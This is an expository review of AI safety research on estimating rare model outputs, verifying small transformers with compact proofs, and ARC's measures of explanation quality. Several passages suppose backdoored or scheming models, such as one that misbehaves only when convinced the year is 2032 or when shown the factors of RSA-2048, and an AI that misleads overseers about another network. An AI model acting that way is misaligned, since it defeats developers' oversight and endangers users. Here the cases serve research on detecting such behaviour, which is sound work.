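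This helps most when a and b contribute equally to the target. In an idealized case, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would show up after about 32,000 samples instead of a billion. If only one of them matters, combining them gains nothing.

### Results

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss, which is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. The baseline was the best single number to give for every token, which is about all that ordinary sampling could offer here. The average losses over the eight distributions were:

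| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

For every model, both importance sampling methods beat both activation extrapolation methods on average. QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish text with the one-layer model. ITGIS did worse as the models grew, probably because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens.

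None of the methods was very accurate. The best average loss on the four-layer model was 1.48, which a method would get if all its estimates were about four times too low, or all about 11 times too high. The loss of MHIS on that model also varied a lot by distribution, from 0.55 to 2.30.

The comparison's setup slightly favored importance sampling. MHIS used 50% more runs to start its random walk, and both importance sampling methods need new runs for every target token, whereas QLD can reuse the same 65,536 for all of them. But QLD didn't catch up even when Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples. It improved for a while and then leveled off. They conclude that QLD's assumption that a and b are independent is a poor one, even though the two are uncorrelated.

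### Later work on the same benchmark

The ranking depends partly on how one scores the estimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to adjusting the estimates with the true probabilities, because nobody would know these in a real deployment. They used the same models and distributions, but scored the methods with a new loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The user can also choose how much more heavily the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no inputs that produced them.

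Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method of their own, GA-AMLS, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It works as follows:

1. Fit a distribution to the model's final activations, and draw a population of synthetic activations from it.
2. Score each member of the population by how close the target's logit comes to being the highest.
3. Set a threshold, discard the members below it, and replace them with copies of the survivors.
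4. Move the copies around at random in keeping with the fitted distribution, rejecting any move that would take them below the threshold.
5. Repeat with higher thresholds until the survivors produce the target token, then multiply together the shares that survived each round.

If half of the population survived each round, 30 rounds would be enough to reach a probability of about 10⁻⁹.

With a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS beat QLD and both importance sampling methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better than GA-AMLS with losses that heavily penalize underestimates, including the Itakura–Saito loss, because QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu suggest that somebody auditing a model for catastrophic risks may prefer this bias, while somebody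 who can't tolerate many false alarms may prefer GA-AMLS.

GA-AMLS still fits a distribution that treats the rescaled coordinates of the activations as independent. Parulekar and Liu traced some of the method's worst underestimates to this distribution having the wrong tails.

The paper also describes three projects on rare behavior in longer texts. Jones and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each query in a small test set is to produce a given behavior, then use extreme value statistics to forecast the risk at deployment scale. Angell and colleagues (2026) fix one query and estimate how often a model will give a harmful answer. They steer the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweight the results as in importance sampling. Dorman and colleagues (2026) take random walks through complete responses. Behavior in longer texts is closer to what developers worry about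 than the choice of a single token, but all three projects depend on sampling.

### What the winning methods leave out

In his talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton classes importance sampling as sampling and QLD as a method that uses the model's internals. He calls the division somewhat arbitrary, because importance sampling also uses gradients. By ARC's later, stricter rule, none of these methods is fully mechanistic. QLD presumes independence, as a mechanistic estimator might, but it estimates the distributions of a and b from samples. The rule's exception for facts about the world doesn't cover this, because Wu and Hilton defined the input distributions themselves.

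The success of importance sampling does little to advance ARC's program because the method has to find inputs that produce the rare output. This is at least as hard as red-teaming, in which people search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, which developers already do. If the search fails, as it might with a model that misbehaves only when given convincing evidence that the year is 2032, the estimate is zero and developers have nothing to train on.

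An output's probability can be easy to estimate even when finding an input that produces it is computationally infeasible. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns any input into a string of 256 bits. We can't feasibly find an input that gives a particular string, but if we treat the output as random, we can estimate that string's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶. Wu and Hilton use this example to explain why they remained interested in activation extrapolation after other methods had outperformed it.

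However, Matolcsi, who contributed to the theory behind the experiment, describes it as a negative result for ARC's methods in his essay *Low Probability Estimation* (which shares its title with Hilton's talk). I think this is fair as a description of QLD. The experiment is weaker evidence against explanations in general, because QLD used only the last layer's activations and did not explain how the earlier layers produced them.

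ARC responded by moving to simpler networks. A trained transformer contains a lot of structure, and a mechanistic estimator would have to find and use all of it. A network with random weights has no learned structure, so researchers can look for the best algorithm and prove things about it before adding structure. Wilson Wu and colleagues later found that for random MLPs, the advantage of their estimates over sampling grew as the event became rarer.

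### Lost in the noise

Real catastrophes are also much harder to describe than single tokens. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a company worried about one token could filter it out. They point out that a formal definition can cover more than it might seem to. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could be defined as GPT-4 outputting "yes" when asked whether the code contains bugs. But an estimator would then have to account for GPT-4 as well as the model.

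Matolcsi doubts that low probability estimation can work for questions like this. Suppose we prompt ChatGPT with ten random English words. He thinks it is clearly impossible to reliably estimate the probability that the response is at least 100 words long and ends with "I want to kill you", because a story can reach that ending in so many unlikely ways. If ChatGPT can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds.

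Even a correct estimate may be too small to train on. Matolcsi expects the training signal to be "lost in the noise" for the model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048. Developers could train on the logarithm of the estimate, so that going from 10⁻³⁰⁰ to 10⁻³⁰¹ would count as much as going from 10⁻² to 10⁻³. However, if the model had a more likely way of causing a catastrophe, removing the RSA trigger would barely change the total probability or its logarithm.

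ARC responds by changing the distribution to one that developers can describe but not sample from. If the distribution included only prompts that contain the factors, the probability of a coup would be close to 1, and there would be enough signal.

For less extreme triggers, Hilton suggests randomizing whatever the developers can't predict. A fake newspaper from 2032 might fail to convince a model because it names the wrong president, so the developers could randomize the name and any other details they are unsure of. If there were ten such details and each had a one in 100 chance of being convincing, all ten would be convincing in about one in 10²⁰ newspapers, which is too rare for sampling to find. Hilton hopes that an estimator that found the model's internal check for each detail could multiply the ten probabilities, and that training could then remove the behavior, but does not present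 this as a working method.

ARC also appeals to its standard that an estimate only has to reflect what the model "knows". A scheming model presumably has some idea of how likely its signal is to appear, and extracting that belief would be very useful. Matolcsi answers that extracting it is no easier than extracting any other belief that a model would rather hide, such as the color of a ball. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where ARC's research began. He also notes that the belief would be in the model's planning on a single input, so he doesn't see how tracking probabilities across a distribution of inputs would help to find it.

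## Proofs of accuracy for small transformers

An estimate of a rare output's probability can be wrong by any amount, and Wu and Hilton could measure the error in theirs only because they had also run the models billions of times. But if we formally prove from a network's weights that it answers at least 95% of inputs correctly, its accuracy can't be lower, even if the network contains something we haven't noticed. Researchers have produced such proofs only for very small networks, and ARC prefers estimates mainly because the proofs are hard to extend to larger ones.

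### What verifiers prove

Software for verifying neural networks usually proves that a claim holds for every input in a small region. For example, it might prove that an image classifier gives the same label to every picture that differs from a certain photo of a cat by at most 1% in each pixel, a property called local robustness. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) note in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that most earlier work on formally verifying networks proved properties of this kind.

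The cheapest method is interval propagation, which takes the range of each input and works out a range for each activation in turn. Suppose a network computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

which is the distance between x₁ and x₂, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the output lies between 0 and 2. This is true but loose, because the output never exceeds 1. The two ReLUs can't both be positive, and interval propagation ignores the connection between them.

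Splitting the problem into cases gives a better bound. A ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and we can find its largest value with linear programming, a standard and fairly fast method. In the example, the output is x₁ − x₂ if x₁ is larger and x₂ − x₁ if x₂ is larger. It is at most 1 in both cases, so the bound is exact.

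Verification is difficult because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases, one for each pattern of ReLUs being on or off. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Many patterns never occur, and good verifiers rule out large groups of them at once. But the general verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

### From every input to the average

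A single counterexample refutes a claim about every input in a region. But even a network with 99% accuracy gets many inputs wrong, so to bound its accuracy, we need to know how common these errors are.

We can still bound the accuracy by dividing the inputs into regions and trying to prove, for each region, that the network is right on every input in it. We then add up the probabilities of the regions where the proof succeeded, counting all the others as wrong, to get a lower bound on the accuracy.

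At one extreme, the brute-force proof treats every input as its own group. It gives the exact accuracy but requires running the network on every input. At the other extreme, we can prove that the accuracy is at least 0% without looking at the network. Running the network on half of the inputs takes half the work of brute force and gives a bound of up to 50%. A compact proof has to give a better bound than this for the same amount of work, and Gross and his coauthors wanted to find out whether understanding a network's mechanism makes that possible.

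Before this project, Jason Gross worked on verifying the code behind HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic. He said in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025) that the project, which ARC funded, began as an attempt to prove things about networks and became a way of grading explanations of them.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

The networks solve a task called Max-of-K. The input is a sequence of K whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the network must output the largest. Most of the work used K = 4, the largest K for which the brute-force proof was feasible. There are 64⁴ sequences of this length, or about 16.8 million.

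Each network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points, each on fewer than 2.5% of the possible sequences. The networks' average accuracy over all possible sequences was 99.92%.

The network answers at the last position in the sequence. It gives each of the four positions an attention score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each position then contributes to the 64 possible answers in proportion to its weight. We can therefore split the calculation into three paths:

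- The attention circuit (QK) decides how much weight each position gets.
- The output circuit (OV) decides what a position contributes once it has that weight.
- The direct path lets the last number affect the answer without going through attention.

The trained networks use a simple algorithm. The attention circuit gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one. If a sequence contains 50, 49 and two much smaller numbers, the 50 gets about 77% of the weight and the 49 gets almost all of the rest. The output circuit then copies whatever gets the weight. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The direct path and the order of the numbers hardly matter.

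### Using the algorithm to shorten the proof

Each proof consists of a program and a theorem. The program reads the weights and outputs a number. The theorem, which the researchers proved on paper, is that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program makes up nearly all of a proof's length, so they measured that length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

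The first large reduction in computation is possible because attention takes a weighted average. The researchers replace a sequence such as 3, 17, 50, 20 with simpler sequences that keep the 50 and the final 20 but fill the other positions with a single number, such as 3, 3, 50, 20 and 17, 17, 50, 20. They prove that if the network is right on all the simpler sequences, it is also right on the original. Roughly speaking, a mixture of 3s and 17s can't pull the average further from the right answer than the worse of the two would alone. The program therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one other), and can assume the worst case for their order. They call this the cubic proof because the computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

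The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. By the paper's estimates, brute force with the same number of operations could check only a few sequences, so the accuracy it guaranteed would be close to zero.

The saving in computation grows with the length of the sequence. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%. The bounds for sequences of five and ten numbers were 94.1% and 91.4%. Gross told Filan that avoiding the exponential growth took surprisingly little understanding of the network, only the knowledge that it gets its answer by attending to a single position.

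To avoid looping over three numbers at a time, the researchers used the fact that numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so assuming the worst about their contribution lowers the proven accuracy only slightly. If another number is too close to the largest, the program counts the sequence as wrong. In the network they examined most closely, the required gap was usually between 1 and 5, and about 6.9% of sequences were counted as wrong for this reason.

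The shorter proofs also had to avoid combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the largest number. As this number changes, one part rises from 0 to 10 while the other falls from 0 to −10, so the sum is always 0. But if we minimize the parts separately, we get −10. We can avoid this by moving any term that depends only on the largest number from one part to the other before minimizing. This doubled the bound for the basic version of these proofs.

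In all, the researchers tried 102 proof strategies. These are some of the average bounds for four numbers:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Three numbers at a time (cubic) | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Two numbers at a time | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, without the trick for shared numbers | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Two at a time, attention matrix approximated | 67.5% | 2²² |
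| Two at a time, attention matrices never multiplied together | 31.6% | 2²¹ |

Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs both require and provide more understanding. Differences between networks give some support for this. Among proofs of the same type that approximated the attention circuit by a simple pattern, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the pattern better.

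However, the shortest proofs are less impressive than the cubic one. Considering two numbers at a time instead of three cut the number of operations by a factor of 16 but lowered the proven accuracy by 25 percentage points. The later refinements saved no operations on networks this small, because they help only when the vocabulary or the network is larger. The reported lengths also leave out the computation needed to find a proof. The simplest way of finding the gaps took longer than brute force, though the researchers expect this to be easy to improve. The theorems also apply to exact real numbers, while computers round, and the researchers left that difference to future work.

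### Small errors that add up

The bounds become very weak because of parts of the network that have almost no effect on its output. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. One pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, makes up nearly all of the product and is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. After the researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked like random noise.

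This noise is harmless in practice. In the most closely examined network, it changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. A step from one number to the next changes the score by about 7, so the noise is at most about a quarter of that. But a proof has to establish that the noise is harmless, and the shortest proofs have to do so without multiplying the matrices together, because that takes too long.

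One way to bound the noise with little computation is to measure each of the four remainders separately and multiply their sizes. With the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries) as the measure of size, this gives a bound of 2,732 on a quantity whose true maximum is 1.85. The bound is equivalent to about 390 steps, although the numbers only go up to 63.

The Frobenius bound overshoots because it allows for the worst case, in which all the errors point the same way, while random errors mostly cancel. If we add 32 errors of size 1 with random signs, the total is typically about √32, or 5.7, but it could be 32. These networks have an internal width of 32, so the bound overshoots by a factor of about 5.7 each time we multiply two matrices of noise. Four matrices take three multiplications, which gives a factor of about 180. The measured overshoot was about 160,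 close to this estimate for pure noise. In a deep network, the factor would grow exponentially with the number of multiplications.

Gross and his coauthors found a better method, which reduced the bound to 97. This is still 14 steps, so a proof would have to leave out roughly every sequence where the second-largest number is within 14 of the largest. Only about 36% of sequences have a wider gap, which roughly fits the 31.6% in the table's last row.

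Filan asked why one shouldn't simply multiply the matrices, since this takes less computation than running a network on every input. Gross agreed that it doesn't take that much computation, even in large networks. The main difficulty comes from non-linear functions between the matrices, which almost every practical network has, because one then has to consider all the ways in which they might interact. The restriction in the Max-of-K study is artificial, but it reproduces a problem on a small scale that larger networks would have anyway.

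### Estimating the errors instead

The alternative is to approximate the errors instead of bounding them. Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, did this for a model of the same design that takes ten different numbers from 1 to 64. He estimated its "soft accuracy", the average probability that it gives to the right answer. For each possible value of the largest number, his method works as follows:

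1. Use the weights to calculate the distribution of attention scores for the largest number and for the others, given each possible last number.
2. Presume that the scores at different positions are independent, and calculate how much weight the largest number gets.
3. For each of the 64 possible answers, add up the contributions from the attention head and the direct path, presuming that these are independent too.
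4. Convert the results into a probability for the right answer.

The final estimate averages over the values of the largest number. Wu kept the calculation manageable by storing each distribution as ten numbers, the averages of its ten equally likely parts. Each estimate took about three seconds.

The presumptions aren't quite true. For example, the attention weights add up to 1, so when one position gets more, the others get less. But the errors largely canceled. The model's true soft accuracy was 99.990%, and the estimate was 99.992%. For comparison, the ten-number models of Gross and his coauthors had an average accuracy of 99.88%, and the cubic proof guaranteed 91.4%. The comparison is loose because the models, the inputs and the measure of accuracy all differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

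It was also an easy test, since guessing 100% would have missed by only 0.01 percentage points. For a harder test, Wu made 100 damaged copies of the network by adding random noise to every weight, and estimated the soft accuracy of each. The estimates were about 2.5 points too high on average. Storing the distributions in more detail consistently lowered the estimates, so the size of the error depends partly on an arbitrary setting. Wu was "somewhat satisfied" with the results, and reports that he didn't use them to tune the method. His estimator usually overstated a network's accuracy, which a proof can never do, though the accuracy a proof guarantees may be too low to be useful.

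The experiment also doesn't test the hardest case. Wu's estimator multiplies out all the matrices at the start, as the cubic proof does, so it avoids the noise that ruined the shortest proofs. The experiment shows that presuming independence works fairly well for combining positions in a sequence, but not whether it would work as well for noise that passes through many layers.

### Modular addition and groups

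The Max-of-K networks have no ReLUs, which Gross now considers the hardest part of a network to compress. Two follow-up projects worked on networks with ReLUs.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied networks that add numbers like hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Researchers had already explained most of how these networks work, but not how the ReLU layer produced the right numbers. One team had described that layer by running it on every possible input, which is no shorter than brute force.

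In the new explanation, the layer approximates an integral. Each neuron contributes something like one thin rectangle under a curve, and the exact area under the curve would give the right answer. A proof then has to bound the error from using a limited number of rectangles. The curve repeats around a circle, so its total area is the same from any starting point. According to Gross, this symmetry lets a prover treat the different possible answers as one case and mainly check that a single approximate integral is positive.

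The other project concerned groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. The network receives two operations and must output their combination. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) had proposed, with four lines of evidence, that such networks represent each operation as a matrix and use their ReLUs to multiply the matrices.

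Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), argued that this account and a later one left much of the networks' structure unexplained. They proposed a fuller explanation and turned it into compact proofs, which gave good bounds on accuracy for a large fraction of the networks. They found that many of the networks for which the proofs failed worked differently from the explanation.

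This is probably the best evidence that proofs are useful for grading explanations. The earlier accounts had passed informal tests despite being incomplete, but here, when a proof failed, it was often because the explanation didn't fit the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

These tasks suit the method unusually well, though. Filan objected that group theory is the study of symmetry, so it's no surprise that the networks have symmetries to exploit, and that language doesn't seem very symmetric. Gross replied that the symmetries mean that some details don't matter and some cases are treated the same way, and that he expects both in language, for example with synonyms.

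His next project, which was four weeks old when he described it to Filan in early 2025, tried to apply this to small language models. It used a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activations of all the layers at once as a combination of a few features from a long list. If the features never interacted, one could analyze each feature separately instead of each text. Because they can interact, the proof would have to bound how much each pair does, which would take roughly the computation of running the model once multiplied by the square of the number of features.

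Gross said that the resulting bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless there were nearly as many features as texts. The project therefore aimed to calculate which interactions would add the most error to the proof, rather than to finish it, and to use this to decide which parts of the model need a better explanation.

### Whether proofs could work for large networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. It considers proof too strict a standard, because a prover has to account for every possible interaction between the parts of a network, including those that have nothing to do with its behavior.

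ARC gives the example of an image network in which a neuron that detects curves feeds into another curve detector in a later layer. It seems reasonable to conclude that the later neuron responds to curves because the earlier one does. To prove it, we would have to examine everything else that feeds into the later neuron and rule out an "anti-curve detector" that cancels the signal, even though we have no reason to think there is one.

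The same difficulty appears throughout mathematics. The digits of π look random, and about a tenth of them seem to be zeros, but nobody can prove that this continues forever. If mathematicians can't prove a lack of structure in π, it seems unlikely that anyone will prove it for billions of trained weights. ARC would rather presume there is no structure until somebody finds some.

Gross accepts that randomness is the biggest problem but says he hasn't found a fundamental obstacle to scaling up. He suggests changing the network to make it easier to prove things about. Fine-tuning could suppress noise that serves no purpose. It won't remove noise produced by other parts of the network doing useful work, but those parts might be rearranged so that they interfere with one another predictably. His example is random directions in a space with many dimensions, which are almost always nearly perpendicular.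 Checking this takes a separate calculation for every pair, whereas directions chosen by a suitable rule have a known limit on their overlap.

He also has a reason to want proofs even if humans don't write them. If we ask a powerful AI to explain another network and it returns a label for each neuron, we can't easily tell how far to trust the labels. If it returns a proof, we can check the proof mechanically and judge the depth of the explanation by the proof's length and the tightness of its bound. An AI that wanted to mislead us could leave the bound loose, but it couldn't make a false bound pass the check. ARC's explanations, which humans might be unable to read, lack this protection.

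A bound on average accuracy, like an estimate of it, is usually too coarse to rule out rare catastrophes. The cubic proof, for example, shows only that the network is wrong on at most 4.7% of sequences, when the true figure is 0.08%. Gross points out that one can give dangerous cases more weight without changing the method, since the proof already divides the inputs into cases, but he warns that the bounds might become much worse.

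A compromise would be to prove what one can about the structured parts of a network and treat the rest statistically, for example by computing a random sample of the entries in a large matrix product and inferring that the others are also small. Gross finds this promising and was looking for someone to work on it. He considers it close to ARC's approach but stresses that ARC disagrees. The sampling step would break ARC's rule against assuming that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior.

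## Two measures of how good an explanation is

Shorter proofs usually guarantee less accuracy, and nobody can say how many saved operations make up for losing one percentage point of accuracy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted to grade its explanations with a single number. In June 2024 it proposed surprise accounting, which measures in bits what an explanation assumes and what it leaves unexplained, then adds the two. ARC has since relied more on a simpler measure, the mean squared error of an estimate for a given amount of computation.

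### Counting surprise in bits

If an event has probability p, its surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1/1,024, so they carry 10 bits of surprise. For the behavior of a network, or of any other computation, the formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation is the number of facts it depends on that nothing noticed so far gave a reason to expect. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behavior would still seem to someone who knew only the explanation. The first corresponds roughly to the length of a proof, and the second to the looseness of its bound. ARC notes that the sum of the two is very similar to the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to weigh how well a model fits the data against how many adjustable numbers it has.

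ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which each receive all eight inputs. Each half combines them in pairs through four gates, then two, then one, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The gates look randomly chosen, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

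Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total is 256 bits. ARC reduces this in three steps:

1. The final gate is an OR. It could equally well have been an AND, so noticing this costs 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.
2. The NOT gates follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one of the two wires has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both do or neither does. Checking this costs 15 bits.
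3. The AND and OR gates follow a pattern too. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven pairs of gates, so this costs 7 bits.

After the second step, we know that the paired wires nearest the inputs always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. If we assume the AND and OR gates are random, this correlation halves at each layer, because paired gates of different types still have opposite outputs, while the correlation between paired gates of the same type disappears on average. By the final gate the correlation is −0.125, and it raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125.

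After the third step, no surprise remains. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
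| The NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The explanation in the second row proves nothing, since an OR gate can output FALSE, but it removes more than half of the surprise. The one in the last row is also a proof. ARC doesn't expect the best explanation to be a proof in general. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, for example, the best explanation would probably treat its output as random.

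The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits of surprise and removes 15.08, so finding it lowers the total by only 0.08 bits, although the full explanation depends on it. This may be a problem for automated searches such as the one ARC planned in 2024, which would minimize total surprise by gradient descent. Gradient descent relies on small changes producing visible improvements.

ARC also uses surprise accounting to judge whether a lookup table can explain a network that has memorized facts. It considers the lookup table good enough unless another explanation has a lower total surprise, perhaps because that explanation uses the way the network generalizes.

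### When an explanation is complete

The way the circuit was made suggests that a better explanation, with a total below 23 bits, would exist only by chance. The circuit's designer at ARC chose the gates of the top half at random, made the bottom half its exact opposite, and joined the two with an OR gate. A circuit with randomly chosen gates would fit this pattern with probability one in 2²³, or about one in 8 million. The design therefore involved 23 bits of selection, which is exactly the total surprise of the explanation.

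ARC generalizes this by defining a network as fully understood if we have a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

The definition allows for some surprise because selection can produce unusual behavior without any structure behind it. Suppose we generate 1,024 random circuits and keep the one that outputs TRUE most often. It will look like a one-in-1,024 coincidence, which is 10 bits of surprise, only because we picked it. An explanation with a total of 10 bits is therefore complete. If the total were 50 bits, selection would account for only 10 of them. That would leave a coincidence of about one in a trillion (2⁴⁰) unexplained, so we should suspect that we have missed something.

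The size of a trained network's weights gives an upper limit on the optimization. If the weights take up b bits, there are 2ᵇ possible settings, and a search can at most pick out one of them, which is b bits of selection. For a network with 432 weights of 32 bits each, the limit is 13,824 bits.

This limit rules out some perfectly accurate explanations. One could explain a ReLU network's accuracy by checking every region of inputs on which the network is linear. This can work for a tiny network, such as the ten-parameter one that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explained in *AlgZoo* with about 40 bits. But the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so in a much deeper network the checks would take far more bits than the weights contain, and ARC wouldn't count them as understanding.

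It's difficult to say how far below the upper limit the actual amount of optimization was, because gradient descent doesn't choose from a list of candidates we could count. Many settings of the weights also compute the same function. For example, we can double the weights going into a ReLU and halve those coming out without changing the network's output, so some of the b bits make no difference to its behavior. Even for the ten-parameter network, ARC claims only that the 40 bits "plausibly" match the amount of optimization.

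The surprise depends on what we presume before looking. Noticing that the final gate is an OR adds 1 bit of surprise because ARC presumes that every gate is either AND or OR, with equal probability. If we also allowed XOR gates, which output TRUE when exactly one input is TRUE, and presumed all three types equally likely, it would add log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The choice makes little difference in a circuit, but there are many reasonable presumptions about the weights of a real network, and ARC has no general rule for choosing between them.

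### Error for a given amount of computation

The other measure avoids these difficulties. We make a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy, compare it with the true accuracy, and ask whether sampling would have come closer with the same amount of computation.

A single close estimate could be luck, so we need an average over many networks. Ideally, ARC would train the same kind of network from many random starting points. It takes less compute to add noise to the weights of one network, enough to change its accuracy significantly, and average the squared error over the noisy copies.

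This measure only compares mechanistic estimates with sampling, which becomes more accurate as the computing budget grows. No result on it would show that we have finished, whereas reaching 23 bits did show this for the circuit. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can match the accuracy of sampling at every budget.

### Building the matching sampling principle

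*Competing with sampling* starts with a simpler version of the principle that doesn't work, then builds up to the principle itself. Let M be the design of a network, θ its weights, and M(θ, x) the number it outputs on an input x made of random bits. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, we include the catastrophe detector in M. Let π be an explanation of the network, and let G be the estimator, an algorithm that takes θ, π and a tolerance ε.

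The tolerance ε determines how long the estimator can run and how accurate it must be. Sampling 1/ε² inputs takes 1/ε² runs of the network and has a mean squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. If ε is 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs, and its mean squared error must be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance.

In the simple version, every design M has a mechanistic estimator G, and every setting of the weights has a short explanation π with which G is as accurate as sampling on any budget. This version is flawed because π can contain the answer. If the network's accuracy is 95.3%, π can be the number 0.953, and G can print it. The explanation is short and the estimate is quick and accurate, but neither involves any understanding of the network.

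ARC's solution is to make the estimator answer a random question that the explanation couldn't have anticipated. It splits the input into a context c and a remainder x, and asks for the average output over x for one particular c. With a chatbot, for example, c might be a user's first message and x everything that varies in the rest of the conversation. The explanation has to be the same for every c. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, and a short explanation can't list all the answers. (If c were only three bits long, it could easily list all eight, so the repair depends on there being many contexts.)

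In the final version, for every design M there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights θ there is an explanation π, that together meet four conditions:

- **Length:** |π| ≤ O(|θ|). The bars stand for length in bits, and O(...) means "at most a constant multiple of".
- **Running time:** for every ε > 0, computing G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most O(T/ε²), where T is the time needed to run the network once.
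- **Error:** for every ε > 0, E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(θ, c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M(θ, c, x)]].
- **Method:** G is mechanistic.

In the error condition, E_c is the average over random contexts, and E_x and Var_x are the average and variance over x for a fixed context. The left side is the estimator's mean squared error, and the right side is the mean squared error of sampling with 1/ε² inputs. The same π must work at every level of precision, so the estimates must converge on the true averages as ε shrinks.

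ARC limits the length of π partly because it wants to learn the explanation alongside the weights without slowing training much. It also argues that an object can't contain much more structure than its own size, except by an "outrageous coincidence".

The principle covers every kind of program, including every kind of network. *Competing with sampling* considers a design M in which θ is an arbitrary computer program that must stop after a million steps. An estimator that met the conditions for this M could be adapted to any other design, because one can write any network as a program.

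It also covers more than the simplest kind of sampling. Importance sampling, which did best in Wu and Hilton's experiment, is a program that takes random bits and returns an estimate. If we treat this program as M, its average output is the quantity we want, and its variance is the error of importance sampling. A mechanistic estimator that matches a single run of this M therefore matches importance sampling. The argument assumes the sampling method is unbiased, and it may need a different estimator for each method.

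### A circuit that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs

It isn't obvious why the principle should be true. Random samples are representative whether or not anyone understands the network, while every mechanistic estimate needs a justification. ARC explains its optimism with the example of a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A rough calculation from the gates gives an estimate of 0.5 for the circuit's average output, but the true average is about 0.49.

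A sampler can detect the difference with about 10,000 inputs, since its typical error is then 0.005. The mechanistic estimator needs an explanation for the difference. It can't be an accident, because if the circuit's outputs on all 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs were independent coin tosses, their average would typically be within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of 0.5. So some structure in the circuit must be responsible, and ARC describes two forms it might take.

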